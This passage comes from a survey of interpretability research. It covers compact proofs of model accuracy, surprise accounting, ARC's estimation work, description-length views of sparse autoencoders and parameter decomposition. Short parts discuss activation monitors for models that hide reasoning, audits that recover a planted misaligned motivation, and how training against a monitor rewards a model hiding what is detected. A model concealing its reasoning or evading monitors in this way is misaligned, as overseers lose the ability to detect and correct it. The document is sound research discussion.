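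Gao argues that the ambitious programme does get feedback. Researchers can replace activations with simulations based on written explanations, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much performance remains. Every method currently scores zero on the strongest such tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. Gao cites circuits of about half a dozen attention channels and neurons for behaviours roughly as complex as indirect object identification, for which Wang and colleagues needed 26 whole heads. The smaller circuits come from models trained to have sparse weights, so the comparison favours them, as Gao partly concedes.

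One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objects that complete understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Even a perfect answer to a single question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model. If the goal is only a more robust answer, the commenter sees little to distinguish this approach from the pragmatic one. Another commenter replies that the two approaches have different limits. Using a pragmatic signal to correct a model rewards hiding whatever the signal detects, while deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause.

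A year later, Anthropic's team reported a shift similar to DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives two reasons for the urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more, and investigators need to know what led to recent incidents of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey argues that the first problem makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. One way to inspect activations is to translate them into text, but the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic described in May were too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, and their output still needed independent confirmation.

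### Whether success shows that an explanation is true

Auditors do better with natural language autoencoders even though some of the sentences these produce are false, because a recurring theme can still suggest what to investigate. In the Haiku test, researchers could confirm the auditor's final answer because they had planted the motivation themselves, but in a real audit the correct answer is not known in advance. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, subtracting a direction might have increased misaligned behaviour by disrupting the model in some general way. Researchers would need to subtract other directions of the same size to rule this out.

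Prediction can also improve without any explanation of the mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on CHIVE data to predict whether an edit would change each model's own behaviour, and both improved on kinds of cases that were not in the training data. A true description may also be less useful for a task than a method that explains nothing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen partly by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

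Success is stronger evidence for an explanation when the explanation predicts something that its rivals do not. This test is close to the virtue that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call fruitfulness, and it is stricter than asking whether a method works. Shone and Dunlap give an example from "unlearning", which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Developers can measure success by how much worse the model does on questions about cybersecurity. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Both explanations predict lower accuracy, but only the first predicts that someone could recover the knowledge by getting around the block.

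## Proof length and surprise as measures of understanding

The value of an explanation is easier to judge on a task with an exact answer, such as calculating a model's accuracy. Anyone can do this without an explanation by running the model on every input and counting the mistakes, so an explanation helps only if it reduces the computation required. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure. They use an explanation to write a program that proves a lower bound on a model's accuracy, then grade the explanation by the length of the proof and how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

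Each proof has two parts. The first is a program *C* that takes a model's weights and outputs a number. The second is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights:

$$C(M') \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(l, M'(t))\big] \quad \text{for every model } M',$$

where *f* is 1 if the model's answer to input *t* matches the correct answer *l*, and 0 otherwise. The complete proof is the argument plus a record of running *C* on the model in question. The record is much the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations in it.

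Since the argument holds for every model, a wrong explanation can make the bound loose but not false. Neural-network verifiers are sound in the same sense, but they usually cover only a small region of inputs.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on a task called Max-of-K. The input is a list of *K* whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the model has to output the largest. They trained 151 small transformers with *K* = 4, each with one attention head and no MLP. The average accuracy was 99.92%. (They also checked the approach on 604 models with other values of *K*.)

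The models solve the task by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers in a list are 63 and 62, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 63 and almost all the rest to 62. The order of the list and the direct path that bypasses the head hardly matter.

Two proofs can be written without explaining how the model works. The trivial proof shows that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any model and takes no work to prove. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million lists, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

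The *cubic* proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, lies between these extremes. It uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the numbers in the list. For this kind of transformer, Gross and colleagues prove that the model answers correctly on a list if it answers correctly on certain simpler lists. Each simpler list keeps the largest and final numbers and fills the remaining places with copies of a single number from the original. For example, to prove the model correct on (10, 20, 63, 5), it is enough to check lists such as (10, 10, 63, 5) and (20, 20, 63, 5). There are far fewer of these simpler lists, and the proof reduces the computation further by assuming the worst-case order of the numbers.

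The *sub-cubic* proofs also use the finding that larger numbers get more attention, almost regardless of which number comes last. This lets them treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case and assume the worst about which of them occurs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, counting all the variants. The table shows the main ones, with bounds averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions (approx.) |
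|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | 0% | – |
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Sub-cubic, attention and direct path simplified | 2 million | 61.0% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified further | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column counts the numbers that someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation is right. For brute force, these are the 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million lists. The cubic proof reduces them to a few tables of weights. It also takes about four million times less computation than brute force, with accuracy less than five percentage points lower. This is good evidence that the explanation captures most of what the models do.

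The simplified versions weaken the bound without saving operations at this model size. The number of operations they need grows more slowly with size, but that would help only for larger models.

Gross and colleagues compare a proof to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts of the model to the values that reduce its performance most, which they call *pessimal ablation*. How much this weakens the bound depends on what the researcher knows. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on a quantity *y*. When *y* is 0 the terms are 0 and 10, and when *y* is 1 they are 10 and 0, so the sum is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each term separately can guarantee only 0. A researcher who knows that the second term depends almost entirely on *y* can move its average for each value of *y* into the first term before taking the worst case, and so guarantee the full 10.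 This method raised the average sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

If the measure works, a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound at the same proof length. Gross and colleagues checked this with proofs that assume attention depends only on the size of each number. The bounds were tighter for models in which this assumption was closer to the truth. The trend was clearest for the simplest of these proofs, where closeness to the assumption accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness. They acknowledge that they learned nothing qualitatively new about the models from the proofs, and that they never found a computationally efficient way to handle the copying step.

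### Errors that add up

Simplifying several parts of the model at once can make a bound useless. The table of attention scores in these models is a product of several matrices, and one simple pattern, about 620 times larger than the next, dominates it. Replacing the whole table with this pattern causes little error. A proof would need less computation if it simplified the individual matrices first, which avoids multiplying them out. Each simplification again causes only a small error, but the proof must cover the case where all the errors reinforce one another. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proven accuracy fell to a trivial level.

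Gross and colleagues call this the problem of *compounding structureless errors*. If a layer adds up 100 errors of equal size with random signs, the total is typically about 10 times one error, but in the worst case it is 100 times. After three such layers, the typical error has grown by a factor of roughly 1,000 and the worst case by a factor of a million. To rule out the worst case, a proof must show that the errors do not reinforce one another, and there may be no short argument for this beyond the fact that they look random.

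### Judging rival accounts of one network

Proofs can also help compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used them in the dispute over networks that learn group operations. Its main example is the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, *x* and *y*, and has to output the rearrangement that has the same effect as performing both.

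Earlier researchers had proposed two accounts. In the *representation account*, the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and picks the output that matches the product. This does not explain how a layer of ReLU neurons multiplies matrices. In the *coset account*, each neuron responds identically to all rearrangements in a family, such as those that send object 1 to position 3, and detects when the answer lies outside a certain family. Many settings of the weights would fit this description, including some that would perform badly.

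Wu and colleagues found additional structure that connects the two. The matrices only permute a small set of vectors, and each neuron handles one pair of vectors from the set. In the simplest case there are five vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. This explains the earlier puzzle of why networks learn some matrix representations much more often than others of the same dimension. One of the rarer ones needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

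In a network that followed this account exactly, the score for an answer *z* would depend only on $x^{-1} z y^{-1}$, where $x^{-1}$ undoes *x*. Such a network is right about every pair of inputs if it is right about one. The proof uses this shortcut:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its correct answer beats every other answer, which takes a single run.
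3. Bound how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones on each pair of inputs.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the difference. The real network must be right about all of them.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Brute force proved an average accuracy of 100% in 2.20 seconds, while the new explanation proved an average of 50.4% in 0.75 seconds. The explanation's bound was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. They inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the explanation, for instance by leaving out some of the pairs of vectors. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks without such departures. That figure is biased upward because they selected these networks after seeing the failures, but the failed proofs did reveal real gaps in the explanation.

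A proof based on the coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence against the account, because turning an informal account into a program involves choices, and theirs may have been unnecessarily pessimistic. They also proposed the rival explanation, so a supporter of the coset account might have found a better proof. A poor bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a tight bound that takes little compute to verify is strong evidence for one.

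Causal interventions seem to have the opposite strengths. Supporters of the coset account had backed it with a series of interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results still favored the account.

### Generating the proofs automatically

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand for a particular task, which would be impossible for every behaviour of a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a *crosscoder*, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared list of features. The proof follows the reconstruction error through the network. If the error is at most $\varepsilon^{l-1}$ before layer *l*, then afterwards it is at most

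$$K^{l}\,\varepsilon^{l-1} + \big\| f^{l}(\hat{a}^{\,l-1}) - \hat{a}^{\,l} \big\|,$$

where $f^l$ is the layer's computation, $\hat{a}^{\,l}$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction, and $K^l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. Errors compound here too. Ten layers that could each double an error could together multiply it by 1,024.

Part of the second term arises because features interact. An MLP neuron usually receives contributions from several features, and its output differs from the sum of their separate effects. In a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution to a neuron. Penalizing the other features during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In one layer, using only the strongest feature at each neuron then retained 63% of the performance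 that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

These crosscoders are easier to analyse, but they do not yet solve the original problem, because the bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

### Explanations that assume no structure

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that such failures are inherent in proofs about large networks, because a proof has to bound every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. It is often much harder to prove that these interactions contain no hidden pattern than to prove that they contain one. The center, a research nonprofit, had supported the work of Gross and colleagues and considers it a useful stepping stone.

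People usually handle this difficulty by drawing conclusions without a proof. Asked how often 0 occurs in the decimal digits of π, most would treat the digits as random and answer one time in ten. Researchers who study circuits reason similarly. If an early neuron detects curves and has strong connections to a later one, they conclude that it helps the later neuron detect curves, without first proving that no third neuron cancels its effect.

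The Alignment Research Center calls this kind of reasoning a *heuristic explanation*. It starts by assuming there is no structure, and revises its estimate whenever someone points some out. Its conclusions are less secure than a proof's, because an unnoticed pattern could overturn them, but it can estimate errors instead of assuming the worst case. One of the center's visitors wrote a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K model that roughly follows the cubic proof, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds.

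Without a guaranteed bound, researchers need another way to grade the explanation. The center proposes *surprise accounting*, which asks how surprising a behaviour remains once someone has the explanation:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both terms are in bits, and an event with probability *p* has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The first term counts how many things in the explanation happened to work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. They correspond to proof length and tightness of the bound, but they can be added because they share a unit.

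### A circuit that always outputs "true"

The center's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top half combines them in pairs through seven AND and OR gates until one value is left. The bottom half does the same with those inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. NOT gates, which reverse a value, sit on some of the wires. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations, although it looks random. Each explanation in the table adds an observation to the one above it.

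| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

*No explanation.* Each output could equally well have been "true" or "false", so each of the 256 results contributes one bit.

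The final gate could have been AND or OR, so specifying that it is OR takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(1/0.75)$, or 106.25 bits.

There are 15 pairs of corresponding wires in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both wires have one or neither does. Noticing this adds one bit per pair to the first term, which brings it to 16.

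The pattern means that corresponding wires in the first layer always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. At the next layer, the correlation survives if one of the two corresponding gates is AND and the other is OR, and on average it disappears if both gates are the same type. With gates chosen at random, the correlation halves at each layer, so it is −0.125 when it reaches the final gate. The chance of "true" rises from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits.

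Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Noticing this for seven pairs takes seven more bits. The bottom half is now the negation of the top half, because "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". The final gate therefore computes "X or not X", which is always true, so no surprise remains.

The third explanation is barely better than the second, since it uses 15 bits to save slightly more than 15. But the final explanation depends on the pattern the third one describes, so an automated search that accepted only large improvements would have stopped at the second and missed the final one.

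The way the circuit was built also suggests that 23 bits is the minimum. Its designer chose the top half at random, copied it in negated form to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. That took 23 two-way choices: seven for the gates, 15 for whether to put a NOT in each possible place, and one for the final gate. An explanation leaves nothing unexplained when its surprise equals the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour.

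### What the count depends on

The bit counts in this example depend on an assumption, called the *reference class*, about which circuits are possible and how likely each one is. Noticing that the final gate is an OR takes one bit because the only alternative considered is AND. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would take four bits.

A different reference class can also change which explanation has the lowest total surprise. Suppose only one wire in ten normally has a NOT gate. Two corresponding wires then match 82% of the time, so noticing a match adds 0.29 bits of surprise and noticing a mismatch adds 2.47. The pattern of seven matches and eight mismatches now adds about 22 bits instead of 15. The third explanation's total rises to about 114 bits, which is worse than the second's, while the complete explanation is still by far the best at about 30. Small differences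 in total surprise therefore mean little without a justified reference class, although large ones may remain when the assumptions change. The researchers who proposed the method concede that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary, and in discussing the post they described the problem as unresolved.

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length (MDL), which also adds the length of a hypothesis to what the hypothesis leaves unexplained. But MDL evaluates explanations of data, while surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and evaluates explanations of why it behaves as it does. For the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, MDL would select the rule "always output true", the shortest hypothesis that fits the data. That rule describes the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain why this particular arrangement of gates produces it.

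### Surprise in trained networks

Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, applies the method to recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks process the list one number at a time, using the same weights at each step. The paper defines *full understanding* as having an explanation whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the model.

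The smallest has 10 parameters, handles lists of two numbers and makes about one error in 13,000. The researchers showed that its output depends on the two numbers through six simple linear rules, each of which applies to a different range of inputs. The explanation costs about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the parameters and the rough sizes of four of them.
- 4 bits for checking which of two coefficients is larger in four of the rules.
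- 22 bits for the two remaining rules, where the coefficients have to be equal to within one part in 2,048.

The explanation predicts the error rate almost exactly, so the remaining surprise is close to zero. The researchers judge that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the model, though they did not measure this independently.

They believe they more or less understand a second network, with 32 parameters. They do not yet understand one with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out that several of its 16 hidden neurons track the largest number so far, sometimes leaving one position out. This was enough for them to design a better network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the remaining neurons have dense connections that the researchers could not interpret, and they could not use what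 they knew to estimate the original network's accuracy well. By the standards of most circuit research, this would be a successful explanation, so the criterion is demanding.

### The matching sampling principle

In the circuit example, the behaviour was already known. Developers more often want to learn something they do not know, such as how often a model would do something catastrophic. Testing random inputs is impractical if the event is rare enough. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it would take about $10^{18}$ random samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the estimates.

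Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) generalises this into a conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. For every network architecture, it holds, there is an estimator *G* that does at least as well as random sampling when it receives a suitable explanation. The estimator's inputs are the network's parameters *θ*, an explanation *π* that is at most proportional to *θ* in length, a question *c* about the network, and a tolerance *ε*. It has to meet three requirements:

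1. It takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
2. Its average squared error is no larger than that of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

3. It is "mechanistic".

The random question *c* prevents cheating. A first version of the principle had only one quantity to estimate, so the explanation could just contain the answer. An explanation that must help answer many unforeseen questions has to contain information about how the network works. In another version, an algorithm must also be able to find the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network.

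This goal differs from that of most interpretability research because nobody has to understand the explanation. It may be as large and as unreadable as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it. The Alignment Research Center therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

The third requirement has no formal definition. The center's informal idea is that a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the structure of the network, whereas sampling generalises from examples. Suppose the known structure suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested, out of $2^n$ possible inputs. Sampling would give an average of about 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer $100/2^n$, because nothing in the known structure suggests that the other inputs behave the same way.

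Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, gives a working rule against ever assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to every component as well as to the whole network. An estimator may choose at random which inputs to examine, provided that it draws no conclusions about the rest. The account acknowledges that it will not give readers a complete sense of the concept. The summary of a talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it cannot do so while one of its requirements remains undefined.

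### Random multilayer perceptrons

The clearest success so far is for MLPs with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network. Their method, *cumulant propagation*, works out the approximate distribution of the activations at each layer from the distribution at the layer before. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average output can be calculated without sampling as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40.

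Cumulants are statistics that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. Tracking more orders gives a more accurate estimate but takes more computation. For networks of width *n* and fixed depth, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, whereas sampling takes $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small errors.

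In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the method was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower because the code is unoptimised.

It did especially well on rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with that budget would usually produce no such events. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes several purely mathematical problems on which the center has also matched or beaten sampling, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

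None of this yet explains anything a network has learned. Random weights have no structure to point out, so the explanation *π* can be empty. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, and training to the much harder inductive step. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and the estimator needs information about which ones to track.

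The center hopes to collect this information during training, partly because a finished network's weights might hide the algorithm it learned. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing in practice beyond its inputs and outputs. If weights could hide an algorithm in this way, no analysis of the finished network would recover it, but someone who had watched the training might still know what the network had learned. The researcher describes this part of the programme as half-baked. The center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate, and the researcher says that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

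## Simplicity measured in bits

Jorma Rissanen developed minimum description length (MDL), the statistical principle that surprise accounting resembles, from 1978 onwards. In its simplest form, a sender describes a hypothesis *M* to a receiver, then sends whatever else the receiver needs to reconstruct the data *D*. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises the total length in bits,

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

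In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald uses three sequences of 10,000 binary digits to show how patterns allow shorter descriptions. The first repeats "0001" 2,500 times, so a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The third looks random but has about four times as many 0s as 1s. A sender can describe it with a *two-part code*, giving the number of 1s in 14 bits and then their arrangement in about 7,200, which saves more than a quarter of the length.

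Reducing one term tends to increase the other. A straight line through ten scattered points takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to encode. A ninth-degree polynomial can pass through every point, but it has ten coefficients and usually predicts new points badly. The same trade-off applies to explanations of networks. "It predicts the next word" has a tiny $L(M)$ and a huge $L(D \mid M)$, while the reverse is true of a full copy of the weights.

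### Code lengths as probabilities

If a hypothesis assigns probabilities to data, the second term is the surprise of the data given the hypothesis, $L(D \mid M) = -\log_2 P(D \mid M)$. The first term is harder to define, because few explanations come with a probability. But any code for explanations implies probabilities for them, even if its designer didn't intend it to.

The reason is the Kraft inequality. In a *prefix code*, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends. The lengths $L(x)$ of the codewords must then satisfy

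$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1.$$

The codewords 0, 10 and 11 have lengths 1, 2 and 2, so their values of $2^{-\text{length}}$ add up to 1. Shortening one codeword would require lengthening another. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this correspondence between lengths and probabilities to interpret a measure of complexity as a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before seeing the data. An explanation of length *L* gets the weight $2^{-L}$, so an explanation ten bits shorter than its rival counts as 1,024 times more probable in advance.

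### Sparse autoencoders as messages

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) apply the two-part code to sparse autoencoders. The sender encodes each activation vector as a short list of active features, and the receiver uses the decoder, or dictionary, to turn the list back into an approximate vector. The dictionary is the hypothesis, and the lists describe the data given that hypothesis. Because the reconstruction is approximate, they compare autoencoders that meet the same error tolerance.

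For each active feature, the sender has to say which one it is and how strongly it is active. If $L_0$ features are active out of *D*, and each strength takes *B* bits, the message needs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and by $L_0$ alone, which ignores the cost of naming a feature. With enough features, an autoencoder could store every activation vector in the dataset as its own entry and bring $L_0$ down to 1. It would then be a lookup table, and its "features" would reveal nothing about what different inputs have in common.

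Ayonrinde and colleagues work out the cost for the activations of GPT-2 small with seven bits per number:

| Method | Active entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Published sparse autoencoder | 65 of 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 of 768 | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | about 2,006 |

The paper's figure of 13,993 bits for the last row is the product of $\log_2 D$ and *B*, although the formula adds them. The corrected figure is still higher than the sparse autoencoder's, but by far less. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because its reconstruction loses some information while the other two lose none, as the paper acknowledges.

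By the same formula, doubling the autoencoder's dictionary would add one bit for each active feature. The wider version would have a shorter message only if it used 62 or fewer active features instead of 65. A criterion based on sparsity alone would accept the wider version even if it used 64 active features.

The text itself is an even shorter message. Specifying one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes fewer than 16 bits, and a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 could recompute every activation exactly from the text. If only the message's length counted, the network would be the best explanation of its own activations.

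Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this result with a second requirement, *independent additivity*. Understanding each active feature separately should be enough to understand the whole set. A dictionary of 25,000 features has more than 300 million pairs, so nobody could study every interaction. A linear decoder meets the requirement because it adds up one vector per feature, but GPT-2 does not combine its tokens this way.

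### Handwritten digits and split features

To test the criterion, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different widths on MNIST's handwritten digits. They kept those with the same reconstruction error, rounded the activations to about five bits each, and calculated message lengths from how often each value occurred.

| Autoencoder | Main cost | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, many active features | Stating the strengths | Points and small fragments of digits |
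| Shortest description | Balanced | Longer strokes that several digits share |
| Wide, few active features | Naming the features | Whole digits, similar to training images |

The shortest description also has the most sensible features, since people naturally think of digits as made of strokes. But this judgement comes from looking at a sample of features from one simple dataset, and nobody measured whether the strokes helped people predict anything.

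MDL can also discourage *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Suppose that properties A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can have one feature for each, or three features that never occur together: "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, so it always scores better on sparsity. The number of bits, however, depends on how often A and B coincide. With a separate code for each feature, if A and B are independent, the two features need 0.938 bits per input and the three need 0.954. If A and B occur together in 8% of inputs, "both" is common enough for a separate feature to save bits, and the three features need only 0.685.

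Sparsity is also a misleading measure of simplicity when features form a hierarchy. If half of all texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, separate features for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per text. A sender who first states whether there is an animal, and only then whether it is a bird, needs 1.5 bits. The second method uses more active features on average, 0.75 instead of 0.5.

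### The cost of the dictionary

Ayonrinde and colleagues mostly ignore the length of the dictionary, because it is fixed while the total length of the messages grows with every token. An invented example shows when this is safe. Two autoencoders reconstruct 768-dimensional activation vectors equally well, and every number takes 8 bits. Dictionary A has 16,384 features, with 50 active on each token, and dictionary B has 131,072, with 40 active.

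| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Message per token | 50 × (8 + 14) = 1,100 bits | 40 × (8 + 17) = 1,000 bits |
| Whole dictionary | 101 million bits | 805 million bits |
| Total per token, over 1 million tokens | 1,201 bits | 1,805 bits |
| Total per token, over 100 million tokens | 1,101 bits | 1,008 bits |

A is better for a corpus of up to about 7 million tokens, and B is better for a larger one. The last two rows use the same network and autoencoders, so the researcher has to decide how much data the explanation is for. Someone investigating a single incident might read only a few thousand tokens, and even A's dictionary would take a very large number of bits for that little text.

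### Describing parameters instead of activations

A sparse autoencoder compresses the results of a computation. Its dictionary can be short and accurate without saying how the network produces one set of activations from another. *Parameter decomposition* applies the same principle to the weights, which carry out the computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It splits a network's parameters into components and trains them to meet three aims:

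- *Faithful*: the components add up to the original parameters.
- *Minimal*: the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- *Simple*: each component contains as little machinery as possible.

"Faithful" has a different meaning here from behavioural faithfulness, since two networks can behave identically with different parameters.

The measure of machinery is rank. A weight matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output, and a matrix of higher rank is a sum of such matrices. Braun and colleagues derive their training objective from the description length of the components that the network uses on input *x*,

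$$L(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x} \big(\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c\big),$$

where *C* is the number of components, $r_c$ is the total rank of component *c* across all layers, and $\alpha$ is the price in bits of one unit of rank. The logarithm is the cost of naming the component.

Two rank-one pieces that always work together take fewer bits to describe as a single component, because the sender names it only once. If they often work separately, merging them uses bits on a piece that the input does not need. The researcher sets this balance, and so the resolution of the explanation, by choosing the penalty $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is zero, everything merges back into the original network, and when it is very high, every component has rank one.

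In practice, the method cannot minimise this formula directly, so it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input. It then keeps the most important components and trains them to reproduce the network's output. A further penalty approximates rank.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. The toy model of superposition from 2022 stores five features in two dimensions, and the method found one component for each feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but their magnitudes were about 11% too small. In a second network, 50 neurons approximate 100 functions. The method found a component for each function, even though the functions share neurons. The results were similar when the neurons were spread over two layers, but more of the components mixed two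 functions.

The method was too computationally demanding for larger networks, because each component could be as large as the whole network. It also required extensive tuning. Since rank is measured separately for each weight matrix, the same computation may seem more complex if a network spreads it over several layers.

### A decomposition of a language model

A decomposition can meet all three aims and still be unrelated to the network's algorithm. For example, it could have one component for each training input that gives the right output for that input, plus a final component that makes the sum equal the original parameters. Each input would need only one component, but the decomposition would be a lookup table. Braun and colleagues propose to exclude such decompositions by requiring that the unused components can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the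 output. The lookup table would fail this test because switching on components for other inputs would change the output.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train for this requirement directly. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses only rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. A second network estimates which subcomponents each token needs, while an adversary searches for the most damaging way to partially remove the others. The method also penalizes subcomponents that the network uses often, which discourages packing two unrelated mechanisms into one.

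They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, the decomposition made use of about 10,000, and an average token needed 205. The model's prediction loss shows how much the shorter description leaves out:

| Subcomponents in use | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All of them | 2.72 |
| Needed ones, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 |
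| Needed ones only, under various cutoffs | 2.94 to 3.02 |

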